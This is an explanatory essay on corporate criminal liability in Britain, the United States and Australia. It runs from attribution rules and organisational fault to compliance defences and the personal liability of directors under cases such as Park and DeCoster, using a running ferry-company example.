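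25 Bedford Row raises this objection with another ferry example, in which a drunk and tired senior manager at a well-run company presses the wrong button and leaves the bow doors open. The barristers ask why his mistake should make the company guilty of manslaughter when a junior's would not. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, describes the 2023 rule as extending the practice of identifying a company with its directors to managers below them. That partly answers the question for decisions managers make on the company's behalf, such as skipping inspections to protect a timetable, but does little to answer it for pressing the wrong button, which has nothing to do with the manager's seniority.

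### Large companies and small ones

The identification doctrine favours large companies. In a business like Aron Salomon's, the owner makes the decisions and often does the work, so his crimes are the company's. In a large company, many people have to approve a decision, and those who know about a crime are often too junior for their knowledge to be treated as the company's. The doctrine also rewards directors for knowing little. Barclays avoided trial partly because, on the SFO's case, its executives had withheld information from its board. The Law Commission worried that the doctrine discouraged boards from involving themselves.

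The American rule exposes large companies to a greater risk of criminal liability, because any employee's crime can make the company guilty. If each employee independently had a one in 10,000 chance each year of committing a crime at work for the company's benefit, a firm with ten employees would have a 0.1% chance of becoming guilty in a given year. A firm with 50,000 would have a chance of more than 99%, even though its employees are no more likely to commit crimes. American prosecutors charge only a small share of the companies they could charge under this rule, so they choose which companies face trial.

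Section 250 removes much of the advantage that large companies had in Britain. Varley negotiated for the whole bank, and a court would surely call him a senior manager. He also had authority to negotiate and sign agreements, so Barclays would probably stand trial if the SFO made the same allegations today. But lawyers at the Red Lion event warned that prosecutors may need as much evidence about a company's internal workings to identify a senior manager as they once needed to identify a directing mind.

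Size can still protect a company in another way, because a senior manager must help to run a "substantial part" of its activities. Nadia's ten ships are a quarter of the ferry line's fleet. If the fleet had 800 ships, a court could well decide that she ran too little of the business to be a senior manager, and section 250 would then not make the company guilty of the same crime.

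## Can a company be guilty because of how it is organised?

Prosecutors who rely on section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, or on the American rule, must first find a person who committed a crime, and sometimes nobody did. Suppose the ferry line's technical office learns that a certain winch jams in freezing weather, while crews in the northern region know that their lifeboats hang from that winch, but nobody knows both facts. One January a lifeboat jams during an evacuation and passengers drown. To convict the ferry line over those deaths, a court would have to find the fault in the way the company works, which lawyers call organisational fault. Legislators have also given a defence or a lower fine to companies that organise themselves well.

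### Adding up what employees know

American banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller at the Bank of New England several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and collected more than $10,000 in one bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted it of 31 felonies. McDonough and two former head tellers stood trial with the bank, but none of them was convicted.

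In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the prosecution had to prove wilfulness, meaning that the bank knew about its duty to report and meant to disobey it. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew through their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The First Circuit judges approved this instruction on appeal. They reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their employees, and should not escape liability just because no single employee had all of it. Without such a rule, according to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, managers could protect a company by separating its staff so that nobody knew enough.

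On this rule, the ferry line knew that its northern lifeboats might jam. But knowing about a danger is different from intending to ignore it, and the trial judge in the bank's case did not let the jury find an intention by combining what innocent employees each knew. The jury had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". In judging indifference, the jury could consider whether the bank had told its staff about the law and checked that they followed it.

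In the leading American case on combined knowledge, the evidence suggests that at least one employee knew everything that mattered, so the prosecution hardly needed to combine what different employees knew. A May 1983 memo had told head tellers to report transactions that added up to more than $10,000 in a day. A teller also testified that one of the head tellers knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer".

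Later judges have been wary of this doctrine. In a 2009 case against the tobacco industry, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. doubted that prosecutors could prove a company's intent by combining its employees' states of mind. In 2010 the same court set aside a civil fraud verdict against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, because the jury might have combined facts that individual employees held innocently to find that the company knew its claims were false. Courts and prosecutors have used the doctrine only occasionally, according to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington.

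Combining makes more sense for crimes of negligence, because a court can find conduct negligent without finding any particular thought behind it. Australia's federal Criminal Code therefore allows a court to find a company negligent by looking at the conduct of several employees together, even if none of them was negligent alone, as the Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* sets out. The ferry line's technical office may have had no reason to think any ship carried the winch, and the crews may have had no reason to doubt the winch, but the company may still have been careless if it never compared its warnings with its equipment lists.

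### Corporate manslaughter

Britain applied similar reasoning to deaths in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which took effect on 6 April 2008. Under section 1, headed *Corporate manslaughter and corporate homicide*, an organisation is guilty if:

- it owed the dead person a relevant duty of care, such as an employer's duty to its workers or a ferry line's duty to its passengers
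- the way it managed or organised its activities caused the death
- that amounted to a gross breach of the duty, meaning that its conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of it
- the way its senior management ran those activities was a substantial element in the breach

The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007) confirm that the prosecution does not have to show that any individual was guilty of manslaughter. The jury may consider whether attitudes, policies or accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure. If the Act had applied to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a jury could have considered P&O's failure to put anyone in charge of safety. The punishment is a fine, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Corporate Manslaughter*. Prosecutors can bring this charge only against the organisation, as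 HSE's *About corporate manslaughter* explains, though they can still charge a manager with ordinary manslaughter.

The senior-management element limits the offence, because in 2007 Parliament wanted to exclude deaths caused purely by failures lower down. Parliament defined senior management much as it later defined a senior manager in the 2026 Act. The ferry line could be guilty of corporate manslaughter if its operations director never set up a way to pass technical warnings to the ships, but probably not if she set up a good one and a depot clerk threw the winch warning away.

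In 2011 Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings became the first company convicted under the Act. A young geologist, Alexander Wright, had died when the unsupported sides of a trial pit collapsed on him. The company had only eight employees, and its managing director largely controlled how it dug its pits. The judge fined it £385,000, more than its annual turnover. The Court of Appeal upheld the fine, accepting that it might close the company.

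Prosecutors won roughly thirty convictions in the Act's first fifteen years, nearly all against small or medium-sized firms. One of the larger firms was CAV Aerospace, convicted in 2015. A stack of metal had collapsed and killed a worker at its subsidiary's warehouse after senior managers received repeated warnings about the amount of stock there. Critics argue that the senior-management element brought back the advantage large companies had under the directing-mind test, since the senior managers of a small firm like Cotswold are on site. The figures are consistent with that but don't prove it. After most deaths at work, prosecutors can instead use the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which doesn't require them to prove a gross breach or anything about senior managers.

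### Corporate culture

Australia went further by writing organisational fault into the general part of its federal criminal law. The rule covers crimes that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. A company has the necessary state of mind if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* reproduces the section, which gives prosecutors four ways to prove this:

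- The board committed the offence or authorised it.
- A "high managerial agent", meaning someone senior enough to represent company policy, did so. The company has a defence if it took proper care to prevent this.
- The company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required staff to obey the law.

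A corporate culture can be an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either across the whole company or only in the part where the offence happened. Courts can consider whether the employee had good grounds to believe that a senior manager would have allowed the offence. Suppose a junior officer on one of the ferry line's ships signs false lifeboat records because every officer in the fleet does it and the office never objects. He is too junior for section 250, but an Australian prosecutor could use the fleet's practice to show that the company tacitly permitted the crime.

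Lawyers disagree about whether any individual needs a guilty mind. The law professor Eric Colvin reads the section as locating the fault in the culture itself, even if nobody in the company has a guilty mind. The Attorney-General's Department rejects this in its guide for practitioners. Its example is a crane driver who kills a fellow worker on a site where the company has neglected safety. The company could be guilty of manslaughter, which requires only negligence. If its culture alone could supply an intention to kill, there would be no difference between corporate manslaughter and corporate murder. The guide therefore requires a human agent who acted with the relevant intention, knowledge or recklessness, and treats the culture as the company's permission. On this reading the section does not help with the winch, because nobody knew enough to be reckless.

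Courts have said little about the culture provisions. In 2015 ASIC, the Australian companies regulator, told a senator that it knew of no prosecution based on them. The one prosecution known to have reached trial was against a Tasmanian fishing company, Mures Fishing. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020), Chief Justice Alan Blow called the definition of corporate culture curious because a single rule or policy could meet it. He ended the case before it reached the jury, partly because the crime required dishonesty, which the provisions do not mention. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, report that no court had decided a case on the provisions either way.

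The commission proposed to make clear that a company can be guilty even if no individual has committed a complete offence. It also proposed repealing the fourth route, because it thought prosecutors should not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a culture did *not* exist. The idea of corporate culture has had more success outside criminal trials. Bant and Faugno point out that Australian judges consider a company's culture when they set civil penalties, and that public inquiries used it to judge whether Crown Resorts was fit to run casinos.

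### Systems that show an intention

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, thinks the culture provisions failed partly because nobody could say how a culture amounts to a particular state of mind. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) sets out a theory she calls systems intentionality. She argues that a company has no natural mind, so it can pursue a purpose only through systems of conduct, policies and practices. The system it actually uses therefore shows what it intends.

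Bant compares the company to a cook who follows a recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, without reading the cook's mind. This holds even if a helper beats the eggs while daydreaming or only to annoy someone. If the cook claims to be making a classic cake but keeps producing pancakes and never changes the method, we would conclude that the cook intends to make pancakes.

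In the same way, Bant argues, a company always means to run the system it has adopted. Whether it also intends a particular result depends on the system as a whole, including the steps it leaves out and the company's response when harm occurs. A court may also assume that the company knows the features its system needs to work. A company that says the result was an accident has to prove it. French's decision structure starts with an organisation chart, but Bant starts with what staff regularly do, even if official policy forbids it.

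The High Court of Australia considered this approach in a dispute over Captain Cook College, run by Productivity Partners. Under a government loan scheme, the state paid students' fees directly to the college, and each student then owed the state the fees plus 20%. The college used agents to recruit students, and it knew that some agents signed up people who did not understand the debt or could not do the course. It reduced this risk by phoning recruits to check that they understood and by withdrawing students who had not started their coursework before the debt arose. From 7 September to 18 December 2015, it enrolled students without these controls.

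The competition regulator sued under consumer law, which prohibits unconscionable conduct (roughly, business conduct that offends good conscience). Every court that heard the case found against the college. In its summary of *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia called the enrolment process a "system of conduct". It also found that Blake Wills knew the essential facts and took part. Wills was an executive of the parent company and, for part of the period, the college's acting chief executive.

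In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the seven judges of the High Court of Australia only partly endorsed Bant's theory, as she accepts. Justice Michelle Gordon cited her work and wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Bant thinks two other judges arguably supported Gordon's reasoning. Justice James Edelman reached a similar position, which he called systems liability, but he described systems that people had built with the authority of the company's senior controllers. Bant objects that this would let a company disown a long-standing practice because its senior officers had never noticed it. The decision's official list of key terms includes "corporate systems liability". LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, treats the decision as qualifying the usual view that a company can think only through people.

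The decision is a limited test of the theory. The case was civil, and because Wills knew the essential facts, it did not involve a company intending something that nobody in it intended.

General Motors' handling of the ignition switch would be a harder test of the theory. Like the cook who keeps making pancakes, GM would have to prove that leaving the switch in its cars was a mistake. It probably could for the period up to about 2011, because its engineers had not yet understood the danger. But that proof would rely on what individuals believed, and the theory was meant to make such evidence unnecessary. Bant could answer that GM might prove the mistake from the system alone, by showing that the committee responsible for connecting faults in different parts of the car had failed to do so.

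### Failing to prevent a crime

Britain has also created crimes that do not require proof of the company's state of mind. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation is guilty if a person associated with it bribes someone to win business or a business advantage for it. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company, such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. The directors need not know about the bribe. The company has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

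Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence of failing to prevent fraud, which took effect on 1 September 2025. It applies only to large organisations, defined as those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The associated person must intend to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. It is not guilty if it was the intended victim.

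Suppose the ferry line employs 3,000 people, and a freight salesman wins customers by lying about how much its ships pollute. He is too junior for section 250 to apply, but the ferry line is guilty of failing to prevent fraud unless it can prove its defence. If he falsifies his expenses instead, the ferry line is the victim and commits no offence.

Government guidance on both offences describes procedures under similar headings:

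- commitment from senior managers
- a written assessment of the risks
- procedures in proportion to those risks
- checks on the people who act for the company
- communication and training
- monitoring and review

The ferry line, for example, might notice that its sales staff earn commission on claims nobody checks, and then have an engineer approve the claims. A handbook that bans dishonesty would be weak evidence. According to the 2024 guidance on fraud, a court will rarely find it reasonable for a company to have done no risk assessment.

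A company needs the defence of adequate procedures only after its procedures have failed, which raises the puzzle of how they could have been adequate. A House of Lords committee reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 and concluded that "adequate" should mean no more than reasonable in all the circumstances. On that reading, the defence depends on whether the company took sensible precautions beforehand, and one determined briber doesn't prove that it didn't.

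Few juries have had to decide whether a firm did enough to prevent bribery. The best-known contested case involved Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff. Its managing director had paid bribes to win contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the payments, stopped another and reported them. The firm argued that a small business working from one open-plan office needed only its general rules on honesty and its ordinary controls on payments. In 2018 a jury rejected this defence. By then the firm was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty. The case shows that general rules and ordinary controls may not be enough even for a small firm, but other firms cannot learn from it what would have been enough, because juries do not give reasons.

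Bant and Faugno have a different complaint, that these offences tend to reduce the company's fault to something close to carelessness, even though its precautions, or the lack of them, also show what it values. Their main example is Rolls-Royce, which agreed in 2017 to pay about £497 million over bribery that ran for many years in several countries. They think a company that keeps using a system that allows such bribery has done more than fail to stop other people's crimes.

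### A discount on the fine

American companies have no such defence, but a good compliance programme can reduce the sentence. Federal judges consult the US Sentencing Guidelines, which have been advisory since 2005. For a company, they start with a base fine, usually the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and a figure from a table of offences. They then work out a culpability score, which determines the two multipliers applied to the base fine to get the bottom and top of the range of fines.

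Every company starts with five points. It loses three if it had an effective compliance and ethics programme when the crime happened. It loses two if it cooperates fully and accepts responsibility, or five if it also reports the crime promptly and before the government is about to find out.

Suppose an American court convicts the ferry line, which has 3,000 employees, of the salesman's fraud. Nobody senior was involved, and the base fine is $10 million.

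| | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted at trial, no programme | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10m to $20m |
| Convicted at trial, effective programme | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4m to $8m |
| Cooperates and pleads guilty, no programme | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $6m to $12m |
| Cooperates and pleads guilty, effective programme | 5 − 2 − 3 = 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5m to $2m |

The programme cuts the ferry line's fine by 60% after a trial and by between 83% and 92% after a guilty plea. But if the ferry line had no programme and reported the fraud promptly, its culpability score would also be zero. In that case a programme would be useful mainly because it might uncover the fraud in time to report it.

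If a top executive had taken part, the ferry line's score would rise by four points because of its size, and it normally could not claim the credit for its programme. After a trial, its score would be nine and its fine would range from $18 million to $36 million, before any statutory limit.

To earn the credit, a company must set standards, put senior people in charge, train staff, audit their work and let them report crimes without fear of retaliation. It must also discipline offenders and fix what went wrong. A company can still qualify if its programme failed to prevent the crime, but not if the company unreasonably delayed reporting it.

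The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received credit for an effective compliance programme. Most of the others had no programme. Companies with good programmes are also less likely to reach sentencing, because prosecutors consider the programme when they decide whether to charge the company, offer it a deferred prosecution agreement or drop the case. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice.

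### Do compliance programmes work?

Critics think that companies can get this leniency through paperwork. In 2003 the American law professor Kimberly Krawiec called this "cosmetic compliance". Training sessions and codes of conduct are cheap and easy to show to a prosecutor, but outsiders can't easily tell whether staff take them seriously. A company can therefore look careful while its staff are still under pressure from sales targets to break the law. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud, had a 64-page code of ethics.

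Research gives the critics some support. A 2002 study by Marie McKendall and colleagues compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their safety violations, and found no sign that the programmes reduced violations. Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law, and reported in 2009 that formal compliance systems made some difference to how firms managed compliance, but that managers' own oversight and commitment mattered too. The firms were describing their own conduct, and may have made it sound better than it was.

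Other findings suggest what separates a working programme from a cosmetic one. In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that American industrial sites were more likely to keep a promise to police their own air pollution when regulators inspected them often. In 2020 Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch reported that American companies whose staff used internal whistleblowing systems more went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines.

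None of these studies assigned programmes to companies at random, so they cannot fully separate the effect of a programme from the kind of company that adopts one. A company may set up a programme because regulators have just caught it breaking the law, which makes programmes look ineffective. A good programme also uncovers violations that would otherwise stay hidden, so a company's record can get worse as its conduct improves.

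A court or prosecutor can learn more from how a company uses its compliance programme than from the documents describing it. If the ferry line wants credit for a hotline, it could produce the last twenty reports from its crews and show what managers did about each, especially when fixing the problem meant keeping a ship in port.

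## When are directors and managers personally liable for what a company did?

A compliance programme can reduce the ferry line's fine, but the company still pays the rest. Its directors and managers pay, or go to prison, only if some rule makes them liable as individuals. Holding office is not enough, because the company is a separate legal person, responsible for its own wrongs and debts.

In *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that directors are liable for wrongful acts under the same principles as everyone else. It rejected an argument directors sometimes make, that whatever they do at work counts as the company's act rather than their own. The same act can therefore be a wrong by both the director and the company.

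The rules that make individuals liable differ mainly in what the person must have known. A director is liable for defrauding a customer only if he knew that what he said was false or didn't care whether it was true. But the president of an American food company can be guilty of a crime because there were rats in one of its warehouses, even if he never visited it.

### Doing the wrong oneself

The simplest cases are those where a director or manager personally committed the wrong. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), a managing director presented false shipping documents to a bank to get it to pay his company. According to the case note *Fraudulent Misrepresentation by Company Director*, he was personally liable even though his statement was also the company's.

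A director or manager is personally liable only if he had the state of mind that the wrong requires, and some wrongs require none. In the United States, a manager who personally ships mislabelled food or drugs across state lines commits a misdemeanour, a minor crime, even if he thought the label was correct.

English courts are less willing to hold directors personally liable for careless advice. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), a couple lost money on a franchise they had bought after seeing the company's over-optimistic forecasts. The managing director had helped to produce the forecasts, but the House of Lords held that he was not liable because he had never dealt with the couple or led them to think that he was taking personal responsibility for the figures.

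### Helping or procuring the wrong

Sometimes the company commits the wrong and a director brings it about, as in *Lifestyle Equities*. Kashif Ahmed and his sister Bushra were directors of Hornby Street, a clothing company. For about ten years it sold goods with a logo of polo players on horses and the words "santa monica polo club". Lifestyle, which owned trade marks with a polo player and the words "beverly hills polo club", sued the company and both directors.

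Trade mark infringement is a strict liability wrong, so the owner does not have to prove knowledge or fault. The trial judge held that Hornby Street had infringed Lifestyle's marks, and that the Ahmeds were jointly liable because they had procured the infringement and taken part in a common plan to commit it. He did not find that they knew, or should have known, that customers were likely to confuse the two brands. He thought their knowledge was irrelevant because the company's liability didn't depend on knowledge. He ordered them to hand over 10% of their salaries for the period as profits of the infringement.

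The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this. Lord Leggatt reasoned that an accessory, someone who causes or helps another person's wrong, does not commit the wrong himself, so his liability need not require the same state of mind as the wrongdoer's. For example, someone who induces a breach of contract is liable only if he knows what he is doing, although the party who breaks the contract can be liable without fault. Lord Leggatt thought it unjust to hold a person liable for causing a wrong if he acted in good faith and did not know the facts that made it one, so an accessory must know these "essential facts". The Cambridge Law Journal note *The Mental Element of Accessory Liability in Tort* (2025) supports the result and predicts that the principle will matter well beyond trade marks.

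The Ahmeds knew what their own logo looked like, but nobody had shown that they knew it was likely to mislead customers. A director who has received a letter from the rival's lawyers, with evidence of confused customers, will find it much harder to plead ignorance. In Australia, Blake Wills of Captain Cook College was liable as an accessory because he had that kind of knowledge.

The barrister Wilson Leung asks whether the decision makes too many directors liable, because they have lost any special protection. The danger seems greatest in small companies, where the directors usually know everything the business does. In a large company, the knowledge requirement will protect most directors. The requirement can also leave a victim with nobody to recover money from. Hornby Street no longer existed by the time of the judgment, and the Ahmeds owed nothing. Even if they had been liable, the court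 would not have taken any of their salaries, because ordinary pay for work is not a profit from the wrong.

### Consent, connivance and neglect

Parliament has gone further in many statutes that regulate business. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, headed *Offences by bodies corporate* (2005), an officer is guilty of the same offence as the company if it was committed with the officer's "consent or connivance", or was "attributable to any neglect" on the officer's part. Prosecutors must first prove the company's offence. A convicted officer can go to prison for up to two years.

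Helen Turner, in *Dealing with the controlling mind*, a British safety inspector's guide to the section, explains that consent means being aware of what is going on and agreeing to it, connivance means being aware of it, and neglect means failing in a duty related to it. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 1995)*, a case about unlawful banking, the Court of Appeal held that an officer consents only if they know the material facts that make up the offence and agree to run the business on that basis.

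Neglect does not require knowledge, but judges have disagreed about what a prosecutor must prove instead. In *R v P Ltd*, described in Mondaq's *Consent, connivance or neglect*, the trial judge thought an officer had to suspect the truth and turn a blind eye because he feared the answer, and that laziness or even gross negligence was not enough. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It asked whether the circumstances should have put the officer "on enquiry", so that he ought to have checked whether proper safety procedures were in place.

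Under this test, an officer's ignorance can be part of the case against him. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, warns in *Legal responsibilities of employers* that directors cannot avoid a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they remain ignorant. Barclays escaped trial partly because its board allegedly knew too little, but a director who relied on ignorance about safety would be taking a serious risk.

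*R v Chargot* (2008) made prosecution easier still. A worker had died on a farm when his dumper truck overturned and buried him in its load. The House of Lords held that prosecutors need only show that the company had failed to keep him safe. The company must then prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. Lord Hope thought neglect by a director or other officer could readily be inferred if the danger arose from something under that officer's own direction or control, and less readily the further away the officer's responsibilities lay. According to a Casemine digest, direct operational control supported the director's conviction in this case.

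Section 37 covers any "director, manager, secretary or other similar officer". In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a bookshop's assistant general manager over breaches of fire safety law, and confined "manager" to people with real power to decide the company's policy. Someone who runs a single site will therefore usually fall outside the section. But section 7 of the Act still requires him, like every employee, to take reasonable care at work for his own safety and that of other people his conduct may affect. UKOPA's *Right outcome wrong methods* (2025), a presentation for pipeline operators, covers this duty alongside section 37.

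The law firm TLT lists similar provisions in the Bribery Act 2010, the Fraud Act 2006 and food safety legislation. The bribery and fraud provisions cover only consent and connivance. This looks right, because an officer guilty under them is guilty of bribery or fraud itself, and it would be odd to call someone a fraudster for not checking.

The In-House Lawyer, a magazine for company lawyers, criticises neglect clauses in general because they make a director guilty of someone else's crime when his real fault was failing to stop it. It suggests a separate offence of negligently failing to prevent a serious crime, which would describe the director's conduct more accurately. This would not change much in safety cases, where the company's own offence is also a failure to take precautions.

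### The responsible corporate officer

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes "any person" who ships adulterated or misbranded products guilty of a misdemeanour, and it has no clause about officers' consent or neglect. Adulterated food includes food that is filthy or has been kept in dirty conditions. The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from two Supreme Court decisions about who counts as having committed the offence.

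Joseph Dotterweich was president of Buffalo Pharmacal, a small company that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or below standard. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him on three counts. An appeals court overturned his conviction, reasoning that only the company was the "person" who could be prosecuted, unless it was a screen for its president.

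In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter argued that a company can act only through individuals, so a law against the shipment must apply to the people who bring it about, meaning everyone with "a responsible share" in the transaction. He thought Congress had chosen to place the risk of a bad shipment on people who could find out about it rather than on customers who could not protect themselves. He refused to define a responsible share, calling the attempt "too treacherous", and left the matter to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

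Individualists about corporate agency start from the same premise as Frankfurter, but he used it to widen criminal liability, while they have mostly used it to deny that companies act. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, objected that guilt is personal. Nobody had claimed that Dotterweich knew of the shipments or took part in them.

### Rats at Acme Markets

The justices came closer to a definition in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found droppings along the walls and a gnawed bale of Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him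 that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. In March inspectors found that the warehouse was cleaner but still contained contaminated food.

Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had delegated sanitation to dependable people and that there was nothing more constructive he could have done. He conceded that the system "wasn't working perfectly" and that he was responsible for any result that occurred in the company. The judge told the jurors that being president did not by itself make Park guilty, and that they had to decide whether his position gave him "authority and responsibility in the situation" that led to the charges. They convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

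An appeals court thought the jury should have had to find some "wrongful action" by Park. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Under Chief Justice Warren Burger's test, the prosecution has to prove that:

- the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or to correct it promptly
- he failed to do so

An officer can be liable without having known about the violation. Officers must look for violations and remedy them, and above all must set up measures to ensure that none happen. Burger admitted that this was demanding, but thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run businesses that affect health.

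The Act does not require what is "objectively impossible", so an officer may argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. He must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park had not asked the judge to explain this defence to the jury. It would probably have failed anyway because, as Burger noted, a president who cannot watch 874 shops every day may still be able to keep 16 warehouses free of rats. The most damaging evidence against Park was the letter about Philadelphia, which had warned him that his system of delegation was failing.

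Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the dissenters, read the majority opinion as requiring negligence and agreed with that requirement, but he objected that the jury had not been told about it. He wrote that the jurors were in effect told to convict Park if they found him guilty. "Responsible" could mean that Park held the top job, that he was careless, or that he ought to be punished, and the judge had not told the jurors which.

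### Prison without knowledge

Dotterweich and Park were convicted without proof of a guilty mind, which seemed tolerable because their fines were small. Forty years after Park's case, a judge sent two men to jail under the same doctrine.

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests of the hens and barns had found salmonella more and more often since 2006. In 2010 the company's eggs made an estimated 56,000 people ill. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Staff had falsified safety records and bribed an inspector. The company pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanour, which is a less serious crime. Father and son each pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour as responsible officers. Prosecutors accepted that neither had known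 the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

The DeCosters argued that imprisoning them violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which limits how the state may take away a person's liberty. Several courts had held that the state may not imprison a person merely for a subordinate's crime. In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), two of the three Eighth Circuit judges who heard the appeal upheld the sentences. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the doctrine punishes an officer for his own failure to prevent the violation, not for what his staff did. She added that a crime requiring no guilty mind is constitutional if the penalty is fairly light, conviction does not seriously damage the offender's reputation, and the crime reflects what Congress intended. She found that three months for a misdemeanour met those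 conditions. In 1943 another appeals court had upheld the same term for a company president who shipped bad eggs.

Judge Raymond Gruender agreed only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He read *Park* as requiring negligence, partly because he thought jailing an officer who was not at fault would raise serious constitutional doubts. Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, thought prison required a guilty mind. He stressed that Park had been fined $250, and that the government had conceded that nobody at Quality Egg knew the eggs were contaminated.

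| Officer | What he knew | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dotterweich | No evidence that he knew of the shipments | $1,500 fine, 60 days' probation |
| Park | Earlier warning about another warehouse | $250 fine |
| Jack and Peter DeCoster | Positive tests in hens and barns, but not that the eggs were contaminated | 3 months in prison and $100,000 fine each |

Since Murphy also described the DeCosters as negligent, the decision leaves open whether an officer who took every sensible precaution could go to prison. The procedure is also a worry, because the trial judge made the findings that supported jail at the sentencing stage, where they only had to be more likely true than not. The DeCosters had agreed to this in their plea deals, but another defendant might not.

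They asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Park*, arguing in a petition posted on the FDA Law Blog that the doctrine has no basis in the statute's text, criminalises innocent conduct and fails to give fair warning of what the law forbids. The justices declined to hear the case, which left the doctrine intact, as Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari* explained to food and drug managers.

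Prosecutors still use this doctrine. Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, written in August 2026 by a lawyer for food-poisoning victims, describes recent guilty pleas by a cheesemaker and the owner of a juice company. Both received probation, and the lawyer knows of nobody jailed under it since the DeCosters.

Federal policy has also moved away from prosecuting crimes of this kind. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, under which agencies should focus criminal cases on people who knew their conduct was unlawful and should consider civil penalties for strict offences. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) suggests that the order may matter particularly to food and drug companies. But the order covers federal *regulations* that carry criminal penalties, and the misdemeanour in *Park* is in a statute, so it is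 arguable whether the order applies to it. The health department issued its own policy on referring violations to prosecutors that June, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive. In May 2026 the department listed fourteen FDA offences under the order, seven of them strict, and committed to looking for alternatives to prosecuting the strict ones, Marler Blog reports.

### Naming the responsible person in advance

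A prosecutor under *Park* or section 37 has to work out afterwards who was in charge of what, as investigators did at General Motors. British regulators had similar trouble after the 2008 banking crisis, when senior bankers could say that a decision had been collective or that the failure had happened below them. Parliament's answer was the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. (The "senior managers" of the 2026 Act are a separate category, and their crimes make the company liable.)

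A bank must get its regulators' approval before anyone takes one of its most senior posts, and must give them a statement of what that person is responsible for. If the bank later breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

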